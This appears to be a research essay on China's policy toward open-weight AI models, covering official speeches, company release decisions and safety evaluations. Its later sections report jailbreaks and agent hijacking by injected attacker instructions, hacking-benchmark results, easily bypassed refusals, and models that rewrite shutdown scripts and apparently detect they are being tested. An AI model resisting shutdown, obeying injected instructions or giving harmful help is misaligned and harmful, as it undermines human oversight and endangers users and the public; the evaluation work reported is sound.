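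In June 2025, Fu Hongyu, who directs AI governance research at Alibaba's research institute, argued that regulators should not copy the rules for closed products when regulating open models. Fu said open source has checks of its own, because outsiders can inspect a model, find its weaknesses faster and do safety research on it. Fu therefore proposed that regulators classify open models by risk and divide responsibility among developers, hosts, deployers and users. Alibaba would gain from this approach because it is a leading publisher of open models. The argument is weakest for the most dangerous models, because people who want a dangerous capability will not install a fix.

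The drafts have no legal force, and lawmakers may ignore them. Even if the legislature adopted the liability clauses, they would only protect developers from some claims after a release. The government could still forbid particular models.

### Xi's speech in Shanghai, July 2026

Xi opened the World AI Conference on 17 July 2026, the first time he had attended it in person. His fullest earlier remarks on AI were known to outsiders only through official summaries of closed Party meetings, so a complete public text was unusual.

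In *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System For Global AI*, Xi (2026) gave other countries advice in four "observations", or "four views" in Webster's translation. In the first, on growth, he described AI as a new engine for the world economy and asked countries to use it by encouraging open source, upgrading old industries and planning for new ones.

His second view was that countries should "strengthen risk-awareness and ensure that AI is secure and controllable". He called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep AI "always under human control". He also opposed "overstretching the national security concept", as Lou had in 2025. His third view concerned cultural diversity, and his fourth concerned the role of the United Nations.

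Xi mentioned open source once in the speech and raised the subject of control four times. This count is weak evidence, but it shows how much of the speech people leave out when they quote only the remark on open source.

Xi described China as a provider of "international public goods" in AI, but his practical offers did not require it to release any more models. He promised developing countries 5,000 places in AI training and seminar programmes over five years, cooperation centres with six regional organisations and groupings, and a weather-warning system for 30 countries.

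Xi ended with an old Chinese saying that begins "A man of wisdom adapts to changes", and then asked for steps to "forestall loss of control". In the Chinese original, *携手构建公正合理的全球人工智能治理体系*, which is more pointed than the official translation, Xi (2026) said in effect that the faster AI advances, the more precisely governments must judge how strictly to regulate it, and the more promptly they must improve their safeguards against loss of control. On this view, restraint should increase as the technology improves. Officials could quote the speech equally well to justify stopping a release or allowing it.

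Many foreign journalists focused on the first view. Bloomberg's *Xi bets on open-source AI to challenge US dominance* (2026) presented open source as Beijing's path to global influence. Semafor's *Xi Jinping casts himself as leader of new AI world order* (2026) described Xi as "vowing to challenge US dominance" by releasing open-source models.

The text does not contain that vow. Xi mentioned the United States only as the place where scientists first proposed the idea of AI, in 1956, and he did not promise to release anything. Semafor also said the "historic opportunity" in the speech was open models, but in context it is AI as a whole, and encouraging open source is part of how to seize it.

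The journalists did have some evidence from outside the text. Moonshot AI unveiled Kimi K3, a very large open model, at the same conference, and DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of specialists' comments on the event, describes the timing as "seemingly coordinated". *Regulating open source* (2026), by Trivium China, a research firm that follows Chinese policy, adds that people had been speculating for some time that safety worries would force regulators to stop open releases. Leaving the phrase out could have fed that speculation, so by keeping it in, Xi told companies that they still had permission to release open models.

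Webster rejects the idea that Xi was "doubling down" on open weights regardless of the risk. He thinks the first two views resemble Xi's 2014 statement that development is the foundation of security and security is a precondition of development. The 2023 rules on generative AI also pair development with security. Webster thinks the government knows that the two can conflict, insists on both, and has not yet decided how to balance them.

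Webster's account fits the full text much better. The other reading is correct on the narrower point that in July 2026 China's most powerful politician saw no need to discourage open releases. Trivium's analysis is close to Webster's. It concludes that China "isn't going to walk away from open source" and that the government may put stronger controls on new open-source models and on the distribution of weights. Kendra Schaefer, its author, made a similar forecast in the DigiChina collection, expecting more pre-release testing and stricter rules on what companies may publish.

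Rebecca Arcesati of MERICS, writing in the same collection, singled out *shikong*, or loss of control. Xi had used the word in January 2026 about future technologies in general, but the speech was his first known use of it for AI. She was unsure whether he shared AI safety researchers' worry that a system might pursue goals of its own. The day before the speech, a Party journal had published an essay that seemed to give human control a broader meaning, including preserving human judgement.

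Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group noted that Xi put safety second of four points, whereas leaders' speeches used to leave it until near the end or mention it only as a formality. Lu thinks officials saw dangerous models as a distant concern while Chinese models lagged behind, and take the problem more seriously now that the gap has narrowed. If that is right, Chinese companies' success with open models is one reason for the stronger warnings.

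### Warnings from the Politburo to *Qiushi*

Xi had also expressed most of the second view before. The Politburo, the Party's top two dozen or so officials, held a study session on AI in April 2025, within 100 days of R1's release. According to MERICS, Xi used it to call for an "independent and controllable" system of Chinese hardware and software, where "controllable" mainly means safe from foreign interference. But he also said that AI brought unprecedented risks, and he asked the Party for the same monitoring, early warning and emergency response that he would recommend to the world fifteen months later.

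Technical officials wrote about open models more directly. In September 2025 a national standards committee and China's computer emergency centre published the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, with guidance from the internet regulator. They warned that a flaw in an open foundation model can spread to systems built on it, and that open models make it easier for criminals to train harmful ones. They also listed the risk of losing control over knowledge of nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons, and made preventing loss of control a guiding principle.

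The framework is non-binding advice and does not propose a ban on open releases. But it shows that specialists inside the system had identified the relevant danger by late 2025, so ignorance would be a poor explanation if Beijing later failed to stop a dangerous release. In December 2025, Meinhardt and colleagues noted policymakers' growing concern about misuse of open models.

The strongest warning so far appeared in *Qiushi* on 16 November 2026. In *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战*, an essay on the problems of governing AI globally, Qing Yuan (2026) wrote that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints. Qing Yuan added that during an "intelligence explosion", AI might develop goals that differ from what people expect, and could even threaten human survival. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), a survey of what Chinese officials and companies say about advanced AI,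 reports that some Chinese readers understand the term for "intelligence explosion" (*zhineng baofa*) more loosely, as a burst of intelligence. The sentence about human survival is much less ambiguous.

Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, whom jacquesthibs cites, called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. Other readers may take it as the journal's own opinion and not a change of policy. The essay carries an author's name but no leader's signature, so it does not commit the government to anything. Still, the editors of the Party's main theory journal choose their words carefully, and they kept the passage on human survival in a shorter version posted on the journal's website on 27 November, Qiushi's *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026).

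Qing Yuan treats open source as both a danger and a benefit. The essay describes criminals using open-source tools in 2026 to mass-produce false content that stirred up public opinion in several countries. It also describes flaws in widely used open models, including a single defect that harmed companies in dozens of countries while governments were slow to share information. But Qing Yuan also complains that rivalry between states is holding back cooperation on open-source sharing, and recommends open-source tools for finding vulnerabilities and detecting deepfakes.

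Qing Yuan asked for "red lines" on safety, reasonable room for companies to experiment, and starting with less sensitive subjects such as disaster relief and public health. The essay does not call for slower development or for keeping any weights private. It also does not ask what happens when anyone can download a frontier model, a question one might expect from a writer who really thought such models would escape control. Qing Yuan either did not make the connection or thought it unwise to make it in print.

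Other contributors to *Qiushi* have taken the same middle position in plainer terms. In September 2025, Gou Husheng, the head of a large state consulting firm, credited Chinese open models with breaking an American monopoly, according to China Policy. Gou warned against both "slamming the brakes" on AI out of fear and "flooring the accelerator".

### The promised AI law

A national law could clarify what officials' speeches leave vague. Chinese officials were discussing one by the early 2020s, but put it off when they loosened regulation after ChatGPT. Singer and Sheehan, in their paper for the Carnegie Endowment, see this as part of a cycle in which leaders use technology for growth when they feel that China is technologically weak, and reassert control when they feel it is strong. After R1, leaders were confident but the economy was weak, which gave them reasons both to tighten control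 and to pursue growth.

Officials promised an AI law more often during 2026. The justice minister, He Rong, said at the annual legislative session in March that the government would speed up its research on AI legislation. On 31 July the planning agency (the NDRC) promised faster progress on an "AI Law" by name, according to IT之家's *国家发改委：将加快《人工智能法》立法进程* (2026). On 3 November Wang Ruomeng, a deputy department head at the NDRC, said it would speed up work on a "foundational, comprehensive" law, with safety standards covering the whole life of an AI system. Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) notes that China still had no national AI law at that point. A group at Zhejiang University had released its own draft in October, which suggests that legal scholars were expecting one.

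Wang sought to reassure companies, saying the government would use transition periods and sandboxes to ease the burden of new rules and would keep encouraging open AI development through 2030, according to ifeng. Developers would have to manage risks better and disclose safety incidents and vulnerabilities. Sina Finance's *国家发改委：人工智能安全挑战需要各国共同面对* (2026) reports that Wang mentioned several AI safety incidents around the world that year and asked other countries to help write common safety standards and share warnings.

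Standards for the whole life of a system could well cover its release. An agency that already expects developers to disclose their models' vulnerabilities could ask to see test results before the weights are released. Wang did not announce such a requirement, and the promise to keep encouraging openness suggests that the NDRC, at least, would want any such requirement to be light. The commerce ministry was meanwhile consulting companies on tighter export controls for advanced technology, which could give the government another way to control the release of weights.

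These texts make the government's priorities fairly clear. It wants AI throughout the economy, sees open models as useful at home and an advantage abroad, and insists that AI remain under control. Companies can also learn from the texts that publishing weights is, for now, permitted and welcome. But no official in any of them has named a test result, capability or kind of accident that would lead the government to withdraw that permission. Webster thinks some threshold must exist, since Xi insists on security as well as development, but Webster does not claim to know where it is.

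Officials may have chosen a threshold without publishing it, or they may not have chosen one. The published wording is consistent with both. It is also weak evidence that they intend to act, because they can repeat phrases like "secure and controllable" without committing to anything. A written threshold would be much better evidence, and it is most likely to appear in Wang's life-cycle standards. Neither Caixin nor ifeng reported a date for those standards.

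## Which models were released, and why

Beijing has not published a capability threshold for stopping a release, so the models companies have released are the best evidence of what it tolerates. From January 2025 to December 2026, most leading Chinese developers released their strongest models with open weights. Alibaba, the main exception, kept several of its best models closed, released the weights of one in August 2026, and withheld those of the next in November.

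The table gives the date each model's weights came out or, for closed models, the launch date. Most of these models use only a small part of their weights for each token, which saves computing power. The number in brackets is how many weights they use per token.

| Date | Model | Number of weights | Weights and licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 January 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 | 671 billion (37 billion) | Published, MIT |
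| 29 April 2025 | Alibaba Qwen3 | Up to 235 billion (22 billion) | Published, Apache 2.0 |
| 11 July 2025 | Moonshot Kimi K2 | 1 trillion (32 billion) | Published, MIT with an added duty to credit Moonshot |
| 28 July 2025 | Z.AI GLM-4.5 | 355 billion (32 billion) | Published, MIT |
| September 2025 | Alibaba Qwen3-Max | — | Withheld |
| From April 2026 | Alibaba Qwen3.6-Plus, Qwen3.6-Max-Preview, Qwen3.7-Max | — | Withheld |
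| 24 April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 (preview) | 284 billion (13 billion) in the smaller Flash version | Published, MIT |
| 16 June 2026 | Z.AI GLM-5.2 | 753 billion | Published, MIT |
| 27 July 2026 | Moonshot Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | Published, Moonshot's own licence |
| August 2026 | Alibaba Qwen3.8-Max | 2.4 trillion (95 billion) | Published without some features, Alibaba's own licence |
| 4 November 2026 | Moonshot Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2.8 trillion (104 billion) | Published |
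| 16 November 2026 | Alibaba Qwen4-Max | 2.4 trillion | Withheld |

The table leaves out many smaller developers. By December 2025, more than a dozen Chinese organisations were publishing powerful models, according to Meinhardt and colleagues.

DeepSeek and Z.AI have been the most consistent in releasing open-weight models. DeepSeek announced the V4 preview as "officially live & open-sourced", according to SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard*. NVIDIA's *DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813* (2026) records that DeepSeek published the finished V4-Pro on 13 August under the same MIT licence as the preview. Z.AI, formerly Zhipu, also used the MIT licence for GLM-5.2 (Zhipu, *GLM-5.2*, 2026), and followed it with GLM-5.3 in August.

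Moonshot has published its best models too, but on stricter terms. For Kimi K2, it required only that very large commercial users display the model's name (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*). The licence in Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3* also requires a company that sells access to language models to sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially, if the company and its affiliates take in more than $20 million in any 12 months. Interconnected, a technology blog, calls that threshold "comically low" because almost every cloud platform that resells models exceeds it. Anyone can still download the model, and companies can use it internally without paying.

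Moonshot also launches its models before publishing their weights. It offered K3 on its own platform on 16 July and released the weights on 27 July. It launched K3.1 Pro on 24 October, Beijing time, and released the weights on 5 November, according to 问舟 (2026), in *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*. Regulators therefore had 11 or 12 days to test each model as ordinary customers and still tell Moonshot to withhold the weights. That is a short time for a serious safety test, but it is more than they had with R1, whose weights came out on launch day.

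### Alibaba's changes of course

Alibaba released open weights for smaller Qwen models throughout this period, so its changes in release policy affected only its top models. Jordamøn (2026) dates the move towards closed models to Qwen3-Max in September 2025. The move became much more noticeable in the spring of 2026, when Alibaba launched three closed models in three days: an image generator, a model that handles speech and pictures, and Qwen3.6-Plus.

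Alibaba was under pressure to earn money. *Alibaba unveils third closed-source AI model in focus on profit* (Ding, 2026) describes a restructuring meant to produce income from AI while competition hurt the company's online shopping business. Alibaba had just raised some cloud and storage prices by as much as 34%. Alibaba Cloud promised to keep supporting open source with selected Qwen3.6 models in "developer-friendly sizes", and it published two small ones. *Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power* also mentions changes in the Qwen team's leadership and a new charge for Alibaba's coding tool.

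In August Alibaba published the weights of Qwen3.8-Max. The Qwen team says it had never released the weights of a "Max" model before, though Webster describes this as a return to doing so. The published version handles only text. Customers who use Alibaba's servers also get image input, built-in tools and a mode that answers without writing out its reasoning first.

Like Moonshot, Alibaba wrote its own licence for its large model. According to eWeek's *Alibaba Releases Qwen3.8-27B Under Apache 2.0* (2026), companies that sell access to the model, or sell AI work assistants built on it, need a separate licence once their revenue passes $50 million in any 12 months. Alibaba released a much smaller model, Qwen3.8-27B, under the permissive Apache licence. In eWeek's view, Alibaba is using the small model to attract developers who will later pay for the large one.

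Three months later Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max without releasing its weights. It promised to release smaller versions soon, according to Bloomberg's *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* (2026). Stan's *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (2026) contrasts this with "earlier Qwen flagships". The contrast holds for Qwen3.8-Max, whose weights were released, but not for the closed models that came before it.

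Danger is a weak explanation for withholding Qwen4-Max, although Alibaba emphasised safety at the launch and said it had removed training data aimed at improving the model's hacking skills. Twelve days earlier, Moonshot had published the weights of Kimi K3.1, which scored 67.2 on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of command-line tasks, against 48.5 for Qwen4-Max, according to Alibaba's own charts as reported by Stan. Qwen4-Max did better on another coding test, so it may be stronger in some ways, but Moonshot had already made most of its capabilities public.

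Despite official praise, companies can evidently withhold a leading model without visible punishment, at least for commercial reasons. Alibaba launched its best models as closed models a year after Xi seated its founder in the front row, and it launched another closed model four months after Xi called on the world to encourage open source. None of the reports on these launches mentions an official objection.

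### Downloads, derived models and use

It is hard to count an open model's users because people can run it on their own machines without telling anyone. Researchers instead count how often the model is downloaded from Hugging Face and how many derived models, or retrained versions, other people have published. They also look at traffic on services that run open models for customers.

Most of the independent figures in Meinhardt and colleagues' December 2025 brief extend to September 2025. Chinese developers accounted for 17.1% of Hugging Face downloads between August 2024 and August 2025, slightly more than American developers' 15.8%. In September 2025, Qwen overtook Meta's Llama as the most downloaded family of language models. That month, 63% of newly published derived models were based on a Chinese model.

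Alibaba's own figures are newer and much larger. In August 2026 it counted more than 3 billion downloads and over 300,000 derived models across the Qwen family, eWeek reports. The download total covers more than 460 models and includes a second site, ModelScope, so it is not comparable with the shares above. Downloads also don't measure the number of users, since one company may download the same file many times and another may download it once and serve millions of people.

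Small models probably account for most of these downloads. The Hugging Face page for the full Qwen3.8-Max has shown as few as 978 downloads in a month. The largest models are hard to run. 问舟 puts the weights of K3.1 Pro at about 1.4 terabytes even after heavy compression, far more than an ordinary graphics card can hold. But the danger of a release depends less on how many people download the model than on who they are, because a capable attacker could do harm with a single copy.

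Wide use may also make it harder for Beijing to change its policy later. Singapore's national AI programme chose Qwen3 as the base for its main language model. At least 72 Chinese local government agencies had installed versions of DeepSeek's models by March 2025, according to a report that Meinhardt and colleagues cite. If Beijing stopped future releases, these users would keep their current models but miss later improvements, and some would complain. A limit on only the most dangerous models would affect them less, because they could still receive weaker ones.

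### How far open models trail closed ones

The most recent estimate of how far open models lag behind closed ones is Raschka's, from 3 December 2026. He uses a common scale of scores from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. For each major open model, he counts the days from when a publicly available closed model first reached its score to when the open model's weights were released. By this method, R1 was 130 days behind, Kimi K3 was 95 and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64.

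K3.1 Pro's lag had grown to 93 days by December because nobody had published a stronger open model. It grows by a day every day until somebody does, so an estimate depends partly on when the researcher makes it. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind on the same December date. Chinese companies therefore lead in open-weight models, and a restriction by Beijing alone would delay the spread of the most capable ones by about three months at current rates.

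Other methods mostly give longer lags:

- Epoch AI combines many tests into one index. Its average of four months since January 2026 corresponds to 8 points, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.
- Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), in its September edition, estimated 4.4 months from the length of the tasks that models can complete. By its figures, that length doubles every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones, which would narrow the gap if it continued.
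- *How far behind are open models?*, an undated analysis of 17 tests, found a gap of 4 to 6 months on public tests but 8 to 10 months on private ones. It also found that the gap was smallest around the release of R1.
- Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, looked only at cyber skills, where the leading open model was GLM-5.3, from August 2026.

The difference between public and private test results suggests that some open models look better than they are. Developers can tune a model to a public test or accidentally train on its questions, but they can't easily do either with questions they have never seen. The longer estimates may therefore be more accurate for general ability, although the private-test analysis is probably not the most recent.

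Several Chinese experts told Webster that American companies would probably run into extraordinary dangers first, and he thinks Chinese officials may believe this would give them time to block a Chinese release. The cyber figure is more reassuring on this point than the general figures, since hacking is among the abilities that might worry officials most.

But a model's average score is a poor guide to any particular skill. 问舟 reports that K3.1 Pro scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, above OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 58.2% and almost level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. An open model could likewise develop a dangerous skill early while trailing overall, leaving officials with little or no warning from abroad. Raschka also points out that companies may reach a given score privately before they release anything. That would lengthen the warning only if they told others what they had found.

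### Commercial reasons for openness

A start-up can become known cheaply by publishing a strong model. Webster argues that other Chinese start-ups saw from the attention DeepSeek received how much an open release could help them attract investors and staff. Researchers at these companies also gain credibility with their peers abroad, and Meinhardt and colleagues note that some prominent developers personally favour open source.

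The chip shortage caused by American export controls gives companies another reason to release their weights. Hosting a model takes computing power that they also need to train the next one. Once the weights are public, other companies can serve many of the users on their own machines. This particularly suits DeepSeek and Z.AI, which have no large cloud business.

Releasing open models helps Chinese companies compete abroad with richer American ones, because many customers will accept slightly worse performance from a model they can download for free. Webster adds that people who build on Qwen may later buy other services from Alibaba's cloud. Beijing also benefits from the goodwill these releases create, so the companies' interests abroad largely match the state's.

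Competition then pushes other companies to release open models. Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, had been one of China's strongest advocates of closed models, but the company published the weights of its Ernie 4.5 models in June 2025. Meinhardt and colleagues cite this as an example of the pressure that successful open models put on other developers. A company can't easily charge much for a closed model when customers can download a similar one.

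In December 2025, Meinhardt and colleagues still thought it uncertain whether free models would lead to enough paid business to make a profit. Moonshot and Alibaba tried to solve this problem in 2026 with new licences that let them claim money from the companies that profit most from hosting their models.

Alibaba has the strongest reasons to keep its models closed. As China's leading cloud provider, it has far more capacity to serve users than the start-ups do, and customers who can get a model only from Alibaba may buy storage and other services too. Webster considers this the most likely explanation for the closed Qwen3.6 model. Yet Alibaba also gains when developers everywhere build on Qwen. Given its reversals, Alibaba looks much more like a company trying out business strategies than one following a steady political instruction.

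### How much the state contributed

Several companies were publishing weights before any leader praised DeepSeek. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) lists DeepSeek's V2 in May 2024 and V3 in December. Alibaba published Qwen2 in June 2024 and Qwen2.5 in September. The honours of early 2025 therefore cannot have started the practice, though they might have strengthened it. The policy of supporting open source predates all of these models.

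The motives of companies that turned to open weights after January 2025 are harder to determine. R1 became famous and officials began praising it within weeks of each other, so the dates alone don't show whether Baidu was responding to the market or to the government. Alibaba had limited its largest Qwen2.5 model to research use, then gave Qwen3 a permissive licence in April 2025. That too may have been a response to R1's success, to political encouragement or to both.

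Events in 2026 fit the commercial explanation better. Moonshot promised K3's weights on 16 July, the day before Xi's speech in Shanghai, although the company may have known roughly what he would say. It then published them with a stricter licence than K2's, even though official enthusiasm for openness was at its highest. Alibaba opened Qwen3.8-Max in August, after the speech, but closed its next flagship in November, which makes it less likely that the speech had persuaded the company to open Qwen3.8-Max.

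Companies outside China have also published weights without any encouragement from Beijing. Meta's Llama 2, released in 2023, was the first open model to approach the best closed ones, according to SemiAnalysis, and many Chinese developers at first built on Llama. OpenAI published gpt-oss in August 2025, and Amazon published Ergo in December 2026. So commercial motives can be enough for some open releases, but they may not explain why so many Chinese companies publish their best models while the leading American companies keep theirs closed. Part of the difference is that the Chinese companies are behind and short of chips, and a supportive government could account for some of the rest.

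Meinhardt and colleagues, in a brief published by Stanford University, judge that state support has "played a substantial role" in the success of China's open models but is not the only reason for it. They cite decades of investment in engineering education, public research funding and state help in building computing centres. This judgement is reasonable, but it covers the models' success as well as the decision to publish them, and trained engineers and computing centres help closed developers just as much. Commercial reasons seem to explain why companies release weights better than state support does, and the state's main contribution to that decision may have been to make clear that it would not object.

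If that is right, open releases would probably continue without official praise, because most of the companies' reasons for them would remain. To end them, Beijing would have to discourage or forbid releases that companies wanted to make. The same evidence suggests such an order would be less politically difficult, since companies that publish for profit have no particular attachment to an official slogan. They would object to losing money, but the government could compensate them for that.

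### What officials' inaction can tell us

Officials did not stop any of the open releases in the table. Webster, who believes the government "certainly has the ability" to prevent one, infers that officials did not see DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 as an unacceptable risk. That inference holds if somebody in the government assessed the models beforehand, but outsiders cannot tell whether officials carefully tested and approved each one, asked privately for changes, or paid no attention.

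Outsiders would struggle to recognise a model that officials had blocked from open release. Its developer could offer hosted access and say nothing about the weights, and journalists would probably attribute the decision to profit, as they did with Qwen3.6-Plus. There is no evidence that officials blocked any of Alibaba's models, but a list of published models would omit any that they had.

The releases have also been fairly easy for a government to accept. When Moonshot published K3.1 Pro, a closed model with the same overall score had been available to customers for 64 days. Officials could reasonably think that the weights added little to what people worldwide already had, even if a closed model comes with filters that a downloaded one lacks. They have not yet had to decide, at least publicly, whether to accept a Chinese open model that is the first model anywhere with a clearly catastrophic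 capability.

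## Safety tests of released models and evidence of misuse

Whether officials were right to allow the release of those models depends largely on what the models can do. Government institutes in the United States and Britain have tested several of them, and DeepSeek paid Concordia AI, the Beijing organisation that co-wrote Z.AI's risk framework, to test another. British officials have also described real attacks in which hackers used cheap open models.

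Some of the tests measure how well a model can perform a dangerous task, while others measure how often it refuses to try. Both matter for a hosted service. But people can train refusals out of downloaded weights, so ability is the better guide to the permanent danger created by releasing them.

### American tests of DeepSeek in 2025

In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards institute NIST, published a comparison of three DeepSeek models with four American ones. CAISI tested DeepSeek's R1, its update R1-0528, and the newer V3.1 on 19 benchmarks. It ran the weights on local machines rather than using DeepSeek's own service, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*. The results therefore describe the downloadable models.

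NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that the best American model did better than DeepSeek's V3.1 on almost every benchmark and solved over 20% more of the hacking and software tasks. CAISI also tried a common jailbreak, a way of wording a request so that a model ignores its safety training. R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, then answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. One of the American models, gpt-oss, also has public weights, so openness alone probably doesn't explain the difference.

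CAISI also tested the models as agents, programs that carry out tasks such as handling a user's email. Agents built on R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely as agents built on the leading American models to obey an attacker's instructions to abandon the user's task. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails and gave away passwords. This mainly endangers the people who run the agents, and they can switch to a different model. The jailbreak result matters more here because it means people who couldn't retrain a model could still get harmful answers from the model as DeepSeek published it.

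NIST presented the results as a national victory. Its announcement quoted the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, as saying that "American AI dominates", and NIST also counted how often each model repeated Communist Party narratives. President Trump had directed CAISI in his AI Action Plan to evaluate Chinese models, and an agency with that assignment might favour tests on which they do badly. When CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in 2026, it committed to its main set of benchmarks in advance so that it could not choose them by their results. V4 Pro did worse than DeepSeek's own figures would suggest on several tests that were not in the company's technical report, including one of hacking skill.

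### Hacking ability in 2026

DeepSeek's 2025 models are now weak compared with newer releases. Progress was slow at first. CAISI found that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, the most capable Chinese model when it was released in November 2025, was only modestly better than DeepSeek V3.1, particularly at hacking and mathematics. By mid-2026, Chinese open models were much closer to the best closed ones.

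In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) compared open-weight and closed models on 70 short hacking tasks. The easiest suited a technically minded person with little security training, such as a data analyst, and the hardest required ten or more years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. Z.AI's open-weight GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model released four months earlier. On longer simulated attacks, GLM-5.2 matched a model almost seven months older. In AISI's internal tests of open models released between January and September 2025, the gap between open and closed models had been six to ten months.

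CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own servers. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) also found the model's hacking ability close to that of Opus 4.6. Z.AI had placed the model's coding ability between that of the later Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but GLM-5.2 scored well below Opus 4.6 on a private programming test written by CAISI.

The two institutes then tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 together and published their findings on 23 July 2026, a week after its launch and four days before its weights came out. They used two tests:

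- ExploitBench contains 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. The model must turn each flaw into the most powerful attack it can.
- The Last Ones is a simulated company network of about 20 machines. A complete attack takes 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours.

The results below come from UK AISI / CAISI (2026), except the American average on ExploitBench, which comes from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

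| Measure | Kimi K3 | Leading American models |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32% | 76% on average |
| Flaws that gave the model full power to run its own code | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average progress in The Last Ones | Step 17 of 32 | Step 28.5 of 32 |

K3 also completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best closed models had done so in six and seven. The evaluators concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if someone told it to and gave it a way in. The simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and its designers had left a route through it. K3 might do much worse against a company with competent security staff.

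For an ordinary attacker, the American lead is smaller than the table suggests. To measure full ability, the institutes switched off the filters that the American companies normally run on their servers. Public users of those models still face the filters, but anyone who downloads K3 gets all the ability that the institutes measured. The institutes called their findings preliminary because the way K3 was hosted limited which tests they could run. Their overall estimate of K3's hacking ability rests on ExploitBench alone.

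The two institutes produced useful results on hacking while Moonshot still held the weights, so Chinese testers could presumably have done the same. Biological risks are harder to test, and assessing them thoroughly would probably take longer.

### How readily the models help

K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying to write exploits (programs that take advantage of a flaw) or attack the simulated network. By contrast, GLM-5.2 refused most of the 30 requests CAISI gave it that openly stated a malicious or unauthorised purpose, even when CAISI used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. But it never refused when CAISI gave it ten ExploitBench tasks, which require much the same skills but don't state a criminal purpose.

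Distinguishing legitimate security work from an attack is difficult for any developer, open or closed, because a security engineer checking a browser and a criminal attacking one may ask for identical work. Developers of hosted models can check who a customer is and what else they have asked for. A refusal trained into the weights can depend only on the conversation, and a user can leave out the reason for the request.

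GLM-5.2 also answered sensitive biology questions more often, and in more detail, than the American models CAISI tested, although less often than other Chinese models. CAISI scored whether a model answered and how much relevant detail it gave, but did not check accuracy. A high score might therefore include confident mistakes that would be useless to someone planning an attack.

AISI's testers likewise found that the open models' refusals barely slowed their work. DeepSeek V4 Pro occasionally refused a hacking task, but the testers easily got around this.

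### Concordia AI's assessment of DeepSeek V4 Pro

DeepSeek commissioned the broadest of these evaluations from Concordia AI, which tested V4 Pro 0813, the version of 13 August, for hacking, biological and chemical risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Concordia compared it with GLM-5.3, Kimi K3, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and the model's April predecessor. The testers used every model through an API, so they studied its answers without altering its weights.

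According to Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), the model's dangerous capabilities were below those of the best closed and open models in all five areas. It could help people find and exploit software flaws, but could not carry out a complete attack on a live target without human help. It beat human baselines on some biology benchmarks, and Concordia AI thought it might make certain tasks, such as working out why a laboratory procedure has failed, easier for people who lack the usual knowledge.

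DeepSeek could not revise or veto the findings, and the two organisations agreed the fee beforehand. Still, DeepSeek chose the evaluator, and Concordia AI may want more work from Chinese developers. Concordia AI had also collaborated with Z.AI, the maker of one of the comparison models. Several findings are unflattering to DeepSeek, which is some reassurance. Before this evaluation, most companies that commissioned outside safety audits had been American (范, 2026, *DeepSeek無護欄 4成改寫關機腳本*).

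Concordia AI released the assessment on 25 November, more than three months after DeepSeek published the weights. DeepSeek can use the findings to improve its next model or its hosted service, but they came too late to inform its decision to release this one.

The testers also ran V4 Pro with and without "guardrails", external safeguards that are separate from the model's weights. Jailbreaks adapted to the model's responses lowered its safety scores by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100, depending on the area. Guardrails recovered between 18.2 and 47.3 points, with the largest gain in biology. With guardrails on, V4 Pro was at least as safe as the comparable open models in the study.

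### The shutdown test

In one set of tests, the model had the chance to change a script that would shut it down. Without guardrails, it rewrote the script in 40% of what Concordia AI calls "relevant cases", which may not include all the runs. With guardrails, it did so in 12%.

Both conditions used the same weights. Anyone who downloads V4 Pro gets the model that produced the 40% figure, and would need to add comparable guardrails to get close to 12%. Many companies that run the model themselves will have good reason to add protection, since few businesses want software that resists being turned off, but attackers have no such reason.

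Neither figure reliably predicts how the model would behave in ordinary use. Concordia AI often saw signs that V4 Pro had detected it was being tested, especially in the tests of shutdown resistance. A model that detects a test might behave unusually well, or it might treat the script as an obstacle in a puzzle that the testers want it to solve. The true rate could therefore be higher or lower.

Such behaviour is not limited to Chinese or open models. *Shutdown Resistance in LLMs*, a study of thirteen models in more than 100,000 trials, found that the closed US models Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes subverted a shutdown mechanism to finish a simple task. Some models did so in up to 97% of trials under certain instructions. The set-ups differ too much to compare this figure with DeepSeek's 40%.

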